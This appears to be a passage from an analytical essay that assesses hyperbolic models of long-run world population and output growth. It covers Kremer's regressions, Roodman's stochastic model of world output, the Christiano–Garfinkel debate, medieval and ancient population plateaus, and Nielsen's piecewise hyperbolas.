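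Other researchers' plots also show that the relation changed, although they use overlapping sources. Yakovenko's law has the same form as Kremer's regression, a constant plus a multiple of population. In the same units, its intercept before 1693 is 0.036, close to that of the line through Kremer's early points, and its slope is 0.09, about half that line's slope. After 1693 the intercept is 0.17 and the slope is 0.38. At the 1693 population of 580 million, the implied growth rate therefore jumps from 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year with no change in population. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find flat stretches from 5500 to 1700 BCE, 700 to 200 BCE and 1100 to 1680, with rises in between. They find a slope near one on logarithmic axes only from about 1790 to 1966. By their estimate, growth was about 20 percent faster in the second flat stretch than in the third, when the population was several times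 larger. They smoothed the data, so the exact dates are not very reliable.

Garfinkel thought it fair to judge Kremer's theory by the early data points alone, because everyone agrees that growth rose around the industrial revolution, and the theory differs from its rivals in implying a rise before it. Roodman disagreed. The idea that more people produce more inventions comes from growth theory about modern economies, so he saw no reason to treat modern data as nearly irrelevant. Modern data are relevant to whether people produce ideas, but they cannot show that one rule held for twelve thousand years, because that claim concerns the early period.

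### The 13,000-fold argument

Christiano replied to Garfinkel with a calculation that needs no regression. He assumed that population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

A world of 170 million people in 1 CE would then have had only about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE. Population estimates for that date are poor, but Christiano doubted that they could be so far off. He concluded that growth must have accelerated well before industrialization, and that population estimates spaced widely in time show this better than a regression on many noisy growth rates.

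Fivefold is too high for Kremer's data, in which population grows 3.6-fold, from 170 to 610 million. The argument still holds with the lower figure, since 3.6-fold growth implies an 1,800-fold increase over the earlier period, compared with 42-fold in the data. But like Kremer's own long-period averages, the argument depends heavily on the starting date, as the table shows.

| Starting date | Actual increase by 1 CE | Increase at the growth rate of 1 CE–1700 |
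|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 42-fold | 1,800-fold |
| 5000 BCE | 34-fold | 43-fold |
| 4000 BCE | 24-fold | 20-fold |
| 1000 BCE | 3.4-fold | 2.1-fold |

The discrepancy nearly vanishes if the comparison starts in 5000 BCE, and population grew faster between 4000 BCE and 1 CE than it did afterward. Christiano's calculation is therefore good evidence that growth was slower before 5000 BCE than in later millennia, but not that growth kept accelerating among established farmers. In Hanson's fits, farming came to dominate the world economy only between about 4900 and 4700 BCE, so his growth modes also predict slow growth before then.

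Christiano acknowledged that the end date of the comparison also matters. He thought that a fair test of the two-revolution view should stop around 1500, and that if population only doubled between 1 CE and then, the implied increase over the previous 10,000 years would be about 100-fold, which is far more plausible. Garfinkel defended the regression because one unusual stretch of history might be noise, and a regression shows whether a difference is large compared with the usual variation. Neither method can provide much information about the farming era when the contrast depends on a single slow interval.

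### Rejecting one exponent without rejecting them all

Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out strict proportionality before 1700, if one accepts the data. It does not rule out a smaller positive exponent, and Roodman had objected that such an exponent would still lead to a singularity. He added that *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* sometimes defined hyperbolic growth as B above zero instead of B equal to one, so readers could easily mistake a rejection of strict proportionality for a rejection of all hyperbolic growth. His own estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE was about 0.55. Using De Long's output series, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of the world economy multiplies the absolute amount it adds each year by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

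Garfinkel called the criticism "completely valid" and agreed that B above zero was the more important hypothesis. He had started with B equal to one and only partly revised the draft. He also conceded that he had never stated what result would support the hypothesis. He proposed requiring that the estimate of B not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks.

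The size of B still matters greatly for forecasts. Population grew by about 0.23 percent a year in the late seventeenth century. Starting from that rate, the growth law predicts a singularity in about 440 years if B is 1, in about 890 years if B is 0.5, and in about 4,400 years if B is 0.1. Evidence that B is slightly above zero would therefore have been little help to someone in 1700 forecasting the next three centuries.

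A smaller exponent is also compatible with Kremer's general model. A B of 0.5 requires only that new ideas become somewhat harder to find as technology advances. But the exponent must then stay at 0.5, and between 1700 and 1960 the growth rate rose slightly more than in proportion to population. Random errors in the early figures could make the estimated exponent too low, though errors of 20 percent would raise Garfinkel's upper limit only to about 0.65. Unless the early estimates share some systematic bias, no single power law fits both periods well. Keeping Kremer's mechanism then requires research productivity, or the way ideas build on one another, to change around the start of the industrial era. That would be a regime shift, even if population drove growth both before and after it.

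### Regions that lost contact

Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on when growth accelerated. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas largely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometer, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmania had a density similar to Australia's but lacked even tools like the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of the four surviving societies ranking in order of land area would have been 1 in 24.

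The model fits the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a slope of 3.35 percent per billion people, more than six times the slope in his regressions. With that slope, the model gave the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometer. He suggested that the population of 10,000 BCE may have been larger than he assumed, and that Africa south of the Sahara had too little contact with Eurasia to count as part of the same region. Larger land masses also tend to have more plants and animals that people can domesticate, so a comparison of five regions cannot isolate the effect of population. The comparison supports the view that population size affects invention and is evidence against the version of the model in which technology accelerates by itself. But it covers only a single date, so it cannot show whether the growth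 rate within any region rose smoothly or in steps.

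## Fitting a growth law with random shocks: Roodman's world-output model

Kremer's regressions predict each growth rate from the starting level and add an error that has no later effects. But a plague or an unusually good century changes the level, and under the growth law a different level means different growth afterward. Roodman built a model of GWP in which shocks affect later growth in this way. He dated the paper June 2020. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, but the data in that copy still end in 2019.

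### Why an ordinary regression contradicts itself

Suppose an economy at level 100 grows by 20 percent in an average half-century, and its average growth rate is proportional to its level. Luck adds 20 percentage points in a good half-century and subtracts 20 in a bad one. The last column of the table shows an economy with the same luck whose average growth is always 20 percent.

| Luck | Level after 50 years | Growth in second half-century | Level after 100 years | Level after 100 years, constant average growth |
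|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then good | 140 | 28 + 20 = 48% | 207 | 196 |
| Good, then bad | 140 | 28 − 20 = 8% | 151 | 140 |
| Bad, then good | 100 | 20 + 20 = 40% | 140 | 140 |
| Bad, then bad | 100 | 20 − 20 = 0% | 100 | 100 |

With constant average growth, the order of good and bad luck makes no difference. Under the growth law, good luck raises final output more if it comes early, because the economy then spends the next fifty years at a higher level, where it grows faster. Good luck also changes the outcome more than bad luck does. An economy with neither would reach 149, while two good half-centuries would add 58 to that and two bad ones would subtract 49.

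A researcher who has estimates only for the start and end of the century would apply the rule to the whole century. The regression would predict growth of 40 percent, to a level of 140, with errors equally likely in either direction, but the true average is 150 and the errors skew upward. An equation that is right for half-centuries is wrong for centuries, yet Kremer applied one equation to decades, centuries and millennia. Roodman points out that spacing the observations equally would not solve the problem, because shocks also affect growth within each interval.

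To measure how much accuracy the regression loses, Roodman simulated histories from his model with B set to 0.552, sampled them at dates spaced like the real ones, and tried to recover B. The regression's estimates were on average only 0.019 too high, but their standard deviation was 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his method. The regression is therefore barely biased but imprecise, if history works as his model assumes.

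### The model and how it is fitted

In plain terms, the model has growth that rises with the size of the economy, a constant upward or downward drift, and random shocks:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + σ × y^(B/2) × random shock

Here y is GWP, and s and B have the same meaning as in the growth law. The drift δ is negative if knowledge, tools and skills wear out faster than they renew themselves without investment, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman writes the equation for an instant of time:

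dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term dW is a tiny random step, and the variances of these steps add up to t over t years. Because every shock immediately changes the level, the predictions for a year, a century and a millennium are consistent with one another.

The shocks to the growth rate become larger as the economy grows, but more slowly than the s × y^B term. If that term quadruples, the typical shock doubles. Roodman chose this form for convenience, because it turns the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and finance researchers later adopted. He warns that it may misstate how random economic history was.

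The fitting procedure finds the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole GWP series most probable. For any trial values, the model gives a probability distribution for GWP at each date, given GWP at the previous one. The procedure uses these distributions to calculate how probable each observation was, then combines the results. For example, Roodman's series puts GWP at $120 billion in the year 1000, in 1990 prices. With his preferred values, the model's median for 1100 is about $145 billion, with a roughly three-quarters probability of a value below the $164 billion in the series.

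This is closely related to the growth-versus-level plot, since each step compares growth with the level before it. It also gives how widely the points should scatter at each level and for each length of interval. Roodman uses HYDE's error ranges to give uncertain figures less weight. A figure for 10,000 BCE counts about a third as much as a modern one, and a figure for 1 CE about half as much. His code is public, and he links to a notebook by his colleague Tom Davidson that lets readers rerun and modify the fits.

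### The estimates of B

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series.

| Series begins | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 100 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.630 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 97 | 0.429 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 35 | 0.552 | 0.049 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version, in which doubling GWP raises the part of growth that depends on size by 47 percent, compared with 100 percent under strict proportionality. All four estimates are many standard errors above zero and below one. They also differ by more than their standard errors can explain, so the choice of data adds uncertainty that the standard errors leave out.

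Using annual data lowers the estimate of B by 0.11 or 0.12. Roodman suggests that GWP may swing around a trend in the short run, so that a slower year follows a boom. The model does not track this trend, so fitting it attributes the slow growth after a boom to the larger size of the economy. Ecologists can similarly infer crowding in a population that has merely had a good year. The effect occurs only in the modern data, where GWP is high, so it flattens the estimated relation between growth and level. Data at ten-year intervals are less affected.

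The starting date has an even larger effect on what the model implies about early humans. In the fit that uses the full million years and annual modern data, an economy starting from the GWP of 1,000,000 BCE has a 98 percent chance of never taking off. One of 99 simulated histories took off within a quarter of a million years, and the others never escaped decay. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky, and only a lucky species could look back on its history, or the model leaves out something important, such as the change that language brought. Starting in 10,000 BCE lowers the chance of never taking off to about 1 in 6 billion in the preferred fit.

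### Changing the early data

Roodman repeated the preferred fit with all the early output figures lowered or raised by amounts that depend on their uncertainty. The 10,000 BCE figure changed by a factor of 2.7, the 1 CE figure by a factor of 2.1, and modern figures hardly at all. He also fitted De Long's series, which ends in 2000, and shortened his own series for comparison.

| Data | B |
|---|---|
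| Preferred series, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.552 |
| Early output lowered | 0.492 |
| Early output raised | 0.616 |
| Preferred series stopped in 2000 | 0.595 |
| De Long's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.517 |

None of these changes brings B near zero or one. But the adjustments change growth rates very little, because they move neighboring figures in the same direction by similar amounts. Lowering the early figures adds only 0.0025 percentage points to annual growth before 1 CE and about 0.03 points between 1 CE and 1700. The test therefore rules out a large effect from consistent over- or underestimation, but not from an error in the 1 CE figure alone, which could reverse the apparent acceleration around that date. De Long's series is a check on how researchers estimate early income, but it uses the same population figures.

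A later starting date matters much more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports the result of applying Roodman's method only to data from 1000 onward. He gives it in terms of φ, which here measures how existing technology affects the return on investing output in new technology. At zero it has no effect, and below zero each advance makes the next one more expensive. Roodman converts B into this parameter with the approximation

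φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

His preferred B of 0.552 gives a φ of about 0.2. Davidson gets −1.3, which corresponds to a B of about 0.27. This is still above zero, but each doubling of GWP would raise the growth rate by about 20 percent instead of 47 percent. Without the slow growth of early farming, the series contains less acceleration, and the slowdown of recent decades makes up a larger share of the data. As with Kremer's regressions, much of the evidence for a high exponent comes from the very slow growth at the start of the series.

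### Population alone

Roodman's method gives a B of 0.558 (standard error 0.068) when applied to population from 10,000 BCE onward, with figures every ten years after 1950. Kremer's weighted estimate for his full sample was nearly twice as high, at 1.03.

The regression's small bias cannot account for this gap. The years covered may explain part of it, since Roodman's data include almost three more decades of slowing population growth and exclude everything before 10,000 BCE. The treatment of errors probably matters too. Kremer's regressions give a miss of 0.1 percentage points the same weight in antiquity as in 1960, if the intervals are equally long. In Roodman's fit, the typical shock to population growth is almost eight times smaller in 10,000 BCE than in 2000, so a small miss in early growth counts for much more. Early growth rose less steeply with population than modern growth did,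 so giving it more weight lowers B.

The estimates for population and GWP are almost identical, but they are not independent evidence, because Roodman derived early GWP mainly from population.

The model fits income per person badly. The estimate of B is 1.7, and the typical simulated history reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE. Roodman had expected a worse fit, but the result still shows that not every series with a steep modern rise suits the model.

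### Simulated histories and their setbacks

The fitted model can generate alternative histories that start from world output in 10,000 BCE but have different random shocks. These histories also include declines, which Roodman thinks of as "statistical Black Deaths". In one set of twenty, one history took off by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. A century of stagnation or decline is therefore compatible with the growth law.

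The preferred parameters imply roughly the following for a century that begins at each of these levels.

| GWP at start | Average growth per year | Typical shock to the century's annual growth rate | Chance that output falls over the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion (10,000 BCE) | 0.016% | 0.05 points | 39% |
| $78 billion (1 CE) | 0.16% | 0.15 points | 16% |
| $274 billion (1500) | 0.32% | 0.22 points | 8% |

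Roodman also ran 10,000 simulated histories, each with slightly different parameters to reflect uncertainty in the estimates. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. He called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but joked that this distinction meant little.

The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Roodman chose the parameters that made this particular series most probable. The middle of the simulations was bound to run fairly close to it. The simulated histories also vary widely. Their median takeoff is in 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years, so actual history could have gone quite differently and still stayed within their range. As Roodman notes, the simulations allow for errors in the parameters but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

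He therefore used a stricter test, which computes each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the one before. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one should not help to predict the next. The preferred fit passes the test for even spread, though Roodman cautions that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a failure. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007). The two fits with annual data fail both tests.

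He attributes the failure to long runs in the modern data, where the percentiles climb through the nineteenth century and fall after 1960. The early data also contain a run. GWP grew by an average of only 0.043 percent a year between 1 CE and 1000, and growth in all eight intervals was below the average rate that the fitted equation implies. One such interval would be unremarkable, but eight in a row are unlikely if each shock is independent of the last, as the model assumes. Part of the run may reflect the way McEvedy and Jones filled in their population figures. If the run is real, some lasting condition held growth back, and random shocks are the wrong way to describe it.

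### One variable for all of history

Roodman admits that a model in which GWP alone determines its own growth has "radically caricatured human history". In his model, two worlds with the same output have the same prospects, even if one has many poor people and the other has few rich ones. A model needs at least two quantities, income and population, to represent a Malthusian economy, so Roodman's model may not be able to reproduce both the long stagnation of incomes and the modern takeoff.

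Roodman defends the simplification with a larger model without random shocks, in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed into output and grow with it. He simulated two such economies with the same initial population, but started the other three inputs at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first stayed almost still for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second declined forever. The timing of a takeoff in such a system can depend on tiny differences, and no general formula predicts it. He uses random shocks in a one-variable model as a manageable substitute for this complexity.

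He also shows that as the larger system approaches a singularity, all its growing parts accelerate together, so a single variable describes it increasingly well. This is a good reason to use one variable for an economy that is about to take off, but a much weaker reason to use one for the economy of 3000 BCE, which was nowhere near a singularity.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel said he would be very surprised if one variable, a noise term and a few stable parameters could capture ten thousand years of such varied economic history. Roodman replied that forecasters often do better when they set aside the details of a case and look at broad statistical patterns, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found. Roodman's argument supports giving the model some weight in forecasts, but it does not establish whether the same rule held throughout those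 ten thousand years.

### One set of parameters

The growth-versus-level plot gives some reason to doubt that it did. In Roodman's series, GWP rose 57-fold between 4000 BCE and 1100, while its growth rate rose only 2.6-fold, a local slope of 0.24. Between 1700 and 1960, GWP rose 21-fold and the growth rate 9.5-fold, a slope of 0.74. Slopes between two points are sensitive to the dates chosen, but an estimate of 0.55 could easily result from fitting a single slope to a flatter early relation and a steeper modern one.

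Davidson identifies a later change, starting in about 1880, when families in developed countries had fewer children despite rising incomes. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, which broke the feedback between population and ideas. Davidson therefore sees the slower growth since then as a sign that the model no longer applies, not as evidence against it for earlier periods.

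If he is right, the estimate of B mixes two different rules. Ten of the 35 observations in the preferred fit come from after 1880, and they are among the most heavily weighted. Leaving out just 2010 and 2019 raises B from 0.552 to 0.595. The exponent before 1880 might therefore be higher than Roodman's estimate, although the result also depends on the early figures, as the low estimate from data beginning in 1000 shows. Davidson also suspects that one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business, may have made technological progress seem more self-reinforcing than it was.

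### The missing comparison with growth in steps

To test whether growth depends on the level of output, Roodman compared his model with a version in which s is zero, so that growth has a constant average rate plus shocks. His model fit far better, with a test statistic of 61.7, when anything above 3.8 would have been significant at the 5 percent level.

This rejects a single exponential for the whole of history, which hardly anyone in the debate defends. The serious alternative is a series of separate growth modes. Data from such a series would also fit one constant rate badly, and could produce a positive B. A fair test would give both accounts the same kind of random shocks. It would also have to penalize extra parameters, because a growth-mode model with three eras would need about six (three growth rates, two dates of change and the size of the shocks), compared with Roodman's four. Roodman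 did not run this test, so his estimates provide little evidence about which account is better.

Davidson doubts that the data could settle the matter anyway, because the ancient figures are so uncertain. He thinks the feedback between people and ideas was probably important to long-run growth, but notes that most research emphasizes a change in the structure of the economy around the industrial revolution. He considers the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 compatible with a single slow step.

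In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman himself wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that he gave significant weight to all of them being in the past. He doubted that elaborate mathematics could extract much more from such poor data than informal argument could. He had added random shocks partly to find out whether the apparent revolutions could be noise around a smooth acceleration. He concluded that, within the structure of his model, they could not, partly because output in 1820 was higher than earlier history implied.

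## Reading plateaus and reversals

If the growth rate depended only on the level, a world population of a given size would always grow at the same rate, apart from noise. Kremer's table contains three clear exceptions. Population barely grew between 200 and 600, was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200, and did not grow between 1600 and 1650. The next table compares actual growth with the rate on his fitted line, which rises by 0.524 percentage points per billion people.

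The last column shows how far a point typically lies from the line. Kremer found that the squared distance averages about 1.02 divided by the interval's length in years. The typical distance is therefore 0.07 percentage points over two centuries, 0.10 over one century and 0.14 over fifty years.

| Interval | Starting population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the line | Shortfall (points) | Typical distance (points) |
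|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 | 190 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 400–600 | 190 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1200–1300 | 360 | 0 | 0.19% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1600–1650 | 545 | 0 | 0.28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Each shortfall is about one to two times the typical distance, so random events could explain any one of them. The period from 1200 to 1400 as a whole is harder to explain this way, because its average shortfall is nearly three times the typical distance for a two-century period. The comparison also makes the shortfalls look less unusual than they are, because the large misses in the decades after 1950 largely determine the typical distance.

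If population had followed the line from the year 200 onward, it would have reached about 310 million by 600, instead of 200 million. If it had followed the line from 1200, it would have reached about 575 million by 1400, instead of 350 million.

### Three growth rates at one level

World population was 360 million in 1200 and 1300, and 350 million in 1400. Over the century after each date, growth was zero, −0.03 percent and 0.19 percent a year, respectively. The line predicts 0.18 or 0.19 percent for each. If the estimates are right, something besides the level must have determined growth in this period.

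Kremer's regional figures show how the world total came to stand still.

| Starting date | Europe (millions) | Growth per year | China (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 44 | 0.28% | 105 | 0.09% |
| 1200 | 58 | 0.31% | 115 | −0.29% |
| 1300 | 79 | −0.28% | 86 | −0.06% |
| 1400 | 60 | 0.30% | 81 | 0.31% |
| 1500 | 81 | 0.21% | 110 | 0.37% |
| 1600 | 100 | 0.10% | 160 | −0.27% |
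| 1650 | 105 | 0.27% | 140 | 0.27% |
| 1700 | 120 | 0.31% | 160 | 0.68% |

China lost 29 million people in the century of the Mongol conquests, while Europe gained 21 million and India 5 million. The growth rate of zero for the thirteenth century is therefore the result of regional gains and losses that cancelled out. In the next century the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, but population grew in India and elsewhere, so the world total fell by only 3 percent. Gains and losses also cancelled out from 1600 to 1650, when China lost 20 million people around the fall of the Ming dynasty, India gained 15 million, and Europe gained 5 million despite the Thirty Years' War.

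A single wrong estimate could have produced the medieval reversal. If the world had 385 million people in 1400, 10 percent more than in Kremer's table, growth was 0.07 percent a year in the fourteenth century and 0.10 percent in the fifteenth, with no reversal and hardly any rebound. Clark's series has no estimate between 1340 and 1500 and shows slow growth over that period. It also shows population growing by 0.07 percent a year between 1600 and 1650.

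### What should happen after a collapse

If population alone determined growth, a recovery would retrace the old path, and the collapse would only delay later growth. World population was 360 million in 1200 and 350 million in 1400. On Kremer's line, growing from 350 to 360 million takes about 15 years, so population would return to its 1200 level around 1415, and later growth would come about 215 years late.

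A plague kills people without destroying most of what they know. The version of Kremer's theory behind the fitted line cannot represent this, because in it population adjusts at once to the level technology can support. Kremer also built a version in which population adjusts slowly and its growth depends on income per person. In this version, the survivors of a plague have the same techniques and more land each, so their incomes rise and their numbers grow quickly. Incomes fall again as the land fills up. Fewer people also have fewer ideas, so technology improves more slowly until population recovers.

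Let N be the actual population and N* the population that current technology would support at ordinary incomes. Growth during the recovery is then roughly

growth rate = growth rate of N* + (ln 2 / H) × ln(N*/N)

where H is the half-life, the number of years it takes to close half the gap. On the plot, the collapse carries the points below the line and to the left, and the recovery brings them back above it. The path forms a loop that rejoins the line when the gap has closed.

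If the farming era had a fixed ceiling, N* would not rise during the recovery, and population would grow quickly at first, then more slowly as it neared its old peak. If technology kept improving, population would pass the old peak without slowing.

A large enough collapse might also end the old regime. In the model of *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021), an economy leaves the Malthusian state if its population suddenly drops below a threshold, so the points would never return to the old line. According to the paper, coal and imports from the New World later eased the demand for land as much as losing two thirds of the population would have, whereas the Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people in England.

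### The recoveries of Europe and China

Europe's recovery fits the idea that population alone determines the growth rate. Its population grew by 0.31 percent a year from 58 million in 1200, and by 0.30 percent a year from 60 million in 1400. Growth slowed to 0.21 percent once the population had passed its old peak of 79 million, and to 0.10 percent after 1600, which looks more like growth toward a ceiling than hyperbolic growth.

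China's record, by contrast, shows no sign of a fixed ceiling. Growth was 0.09 percent a year at 105 million people in 1100, but 0.37 percent at 110 million in 1500. The population then passed its old peak of 115 million without slowing and reached 160 million by 1600. After the Ming collapse, it returned to 160 million by 1700 and grew by 0.68 percent a year over the next half-century. On the plot, both recoveries loop above the old path.

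In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel noted that scholars see the arrival of American crops, especially potatoes and corn, as a major cause of China's population surge after 1500. He regarded their arrival as a fluke that obscures the natural pattern of growth, but added that one could also see it as a result of technological progress. Either way, the new crops could have raised the ceiling just as China was approaching it.

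### Wages and population in England

England has records of wages as well as population, so one can check whether technology survived the plague. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity for each decade from 1250 to the 1860s. They reasoned that, with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises. Productivity has therefore stayed the same if wages and population move along one curve, and has grown if wages are higher than before at the same population.

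Bouscasse and colleagues measured the slope of that curve by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law had capped wages at pre-plague levels. Between those two decades, each 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. From 1300 to 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. After 1450, population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, and Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600.

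This is good evidence that technology survived the collapse. Disease, rather than a lack of land, held the population down in the fifteenth century. A land shortage would have lowered wages, but wages were high. The Black Death itself reduced the population by 32 percent in the fitted model, and further losses followed until about 1500.

The recovery was also slow because doubling incomes raised population growth by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year. The half-life of a population loss before the industrial revolution was 115 or 356 years, depending on whether the model lets the number of days worked change. After the loss of a third of the population, these half-lives imply extra growth of 0.24 or 0.08 percentage points a year at first, so a single disaster could depress population for centuries. Two earlier studies put the half-life at 107 and 431 years.

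The same half-lives give a rough test of Kremer's theory when applied to the whole world. If technology had kept improving at the pace his line implies for a world of about 360 million people, it would have supported about 520 million by 1400. The world had only 350 million people then, so growth should have restarted at 0.26 to 0.42 percent a year. In his table, it averaged 0.19 percent over the next century. Recurring plague, slower technological progress, or an error in the figure for 1400 could explain the difference. But the loop his theory predicts does not clearly appear in the world total.

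Three centuries of zero productivity growth in England would fit a farming-era ceiling better than a steady accumulation of ideas, but the evidence for zero growth is not decisive. With the wage slope of 0.7, Kremer's line implies productivity growth of about 1.3 percent a decade in a world of 360 million people. The simplest estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* allows anything from −1 to 2 percent, which includes that rate. The model also had to estimate how the population series before 1530 joins the later one. Another reconstruction gives a substantially smaller medieval population. If that is right, England supported more people in 1630 than in 1300 at the same wage, so productivity had grown.

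### The ancient plateau

The plateau from 200 to 600 CE is longer than the medieval one, and its causes are less certain. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find that the population stayed nearly constant at about 200 million for more than 500 years, at a time when almost a quarter of humanity lived in the Roman Empire. In Durand's estimates the plateau lasts even longer, with 300 million people in 1 CE and 310 million in 1000.

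Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) explain the halt in growth by a limit on how many people the Earth could support. They divide the past 5,000 years into two phases, in each of which population grew faster than exponentially until it met that limit. The first phase reached 220 million people by the year 1, and population then fell to 190 million by 400. Each phase would appear on the plot as a hump, with the growth rate rising as population grew and then dropping to zero.

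Kremer's table contains such a hump. As population rose from 27 million in 2000 BCE to 190 million in 200 CE, annual growth over successive intervals was 0.062, 0.139, 0.135, 0.062, 0.056 and 0 percent. Independent random shocks could produce this sequence only by coincidence. But the hump may reflect McEvedy and Jones's belief that population levels off after each great advance.

A single ceiling on world population fits the regional figures badly. Between AD 200 and 600, Europe shrank from 36 to 26 million people and China from 63 to 50 million, while India grew from 41 to 53 million and the rest of the world from 50 to 71 million. Separate regional ceilings could explain why Europe and China stopped growing, but not why Europe lost more than a quarter of its people.

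Nemčok and Taagepera, in *World population boom and stall*, connect the plateau with the break-up of the Han, Roman and Kushan empires, which together ruled more than half of humanity around 100 CE. They attribute these collapses partly to demographic and technological limits, but political collapse could equally have caused the population losses. They also suggest that better use of written records may have later raised the ceiling. The article is inconsistent about when growth stopped, giving after 250 BCE in one passage and around 100 BCE in another.

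Treating all three plateaus as ceilings would be harder still. The ceilings would be 190, 360 and 545 million, each less than double the one before. Population began growing again only fifty years after it reached the third, so the years from 1600 to 1650 look much more like a temporary disaster than a ceiling.

A single growth law with random shocks could still explain the plateaus, and Roodman's simulations include similar setbacks. But the shocks would have to persist, as plague did in England and decline did in Europe and China after 200, whereas Roodman's shocks are independent of one another. Adding persistent shocks would make the model more realistic, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the growth law itself had changed.

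### Nielsen's separate hyperbolas

Nielsen fits three hyperbolas to world population, each with its own constant of proportionality between growth rate and population. Transitions from 500 BCE to 500 CE and from 1200 to 1400 CE separate them.

| Period | Growth per year per billion people | Population on the fitted curve (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 2.21% | 4.6 to 114 | 0.010% to 0.252% |
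| 500–1200 | 0.34% | 192 to 357 | 0.066% to 0.123% |
| 1400–1950 | 0.45% | 350 to 2,558 | 0.157% to 1.14% |

The earliest hyperbola would have reached infinity around 100 BCE, so the population had to stop following it before then. Between 500 BCE and 500 CE, the fitted population rose by two thirds while its growth rate fell by three quarters. If a larger population caused faster growth, the effect was much weaker afterward, and Nielsen's equations do not explain why.

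The three hyperbolas have two free parameters each, or six in all. The start and end dates of the two transitions add four more, and the end of the last hyperbola in 1950 adds another, for a total of eleven. Kremer's line has two parameters and Roodman's model has four. Nielsen still has no equation for the transitions, which contain the whole medieval plateau and most of the ancient one. The curves fit well partly because they leave out these centuries, which are the hardest to fit.

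Christiano raised a similar objection to growth modes in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He had fitted curves to simulated histories and found that joining two unrelated curves often gives a good-looking fit, even when a single noisy process produced the data.

Nielsen attributes the medieval transition to five catastrophes between 1260 and 1369, including the Mongol conquests, two famines and the Black Death. He calls their effect a small distortion, but his curves imply a large one. If the hyperbola of 500 to 1200 had continued, there would have been 473 million people in 1400, while the next hyperbola starts at 350 million. The death tolls are also uncertain. Nielsen's 2015 paper gives 25 million for the Black Death, and *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) gives 75 million.

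He suggests that growth was about 30 percent faster after 1400, relative to population, because people respond to a crisis by having more children or otherwise making up their losses. That could explain a rebound of a century or two, but the faster hyperbola lasts until 1950, long after population had recovered.

### Was there a takeoff?

Nielsen's strongest claim is that population never took off, and that the industrial revolution had no effect on its growth. He argues mainly against the economist Oded Galor, whose unified growth theory describes a long stagnation that ended suddenly, around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 elsewhere.

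Nielsen (2016), in *Unified growth theory contradicted by the mathematical analysis*, fits one hyperbola to Maddison's world population figures from 1000 to 1950. Those data have large gaps before 1500, so the medieval reversal does not appear. The curve gives a population of 747 million in 1700, 22 percent above Kremer's figure of 610 million, but it is only 5 percent above his figure in 1900. Between those years, population grew by 0.49 percent a year in Kremer's data and 0.41 percent on the curve, which is evidence of some acceleration beyond the hyperbola.

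Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a takeoff. Nielsen counts only a change from stagnation to growth, not one from slow to faster growth. His regional fits contain large changes of the second kind. The growth rate at a given population became 3.2 times higher in Africa around 1840, and 4.1 times higher in Latin America after the population collapse of the sixteenth century. Latin America's fitted curves pass through 19 million people in 1500 and again around 1790, with growth of 0.16 percent a year the first time and 0.64 percent the second. That is a very large recovery loop, but by 1790 the region also had contact with Old World technology.

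Nielsen also argues that a stagnant population should show visible random fluctuations, and that their absence is evidence against stagnation. But when estimates are centuries apart, most fluctuations would not appear in the data.

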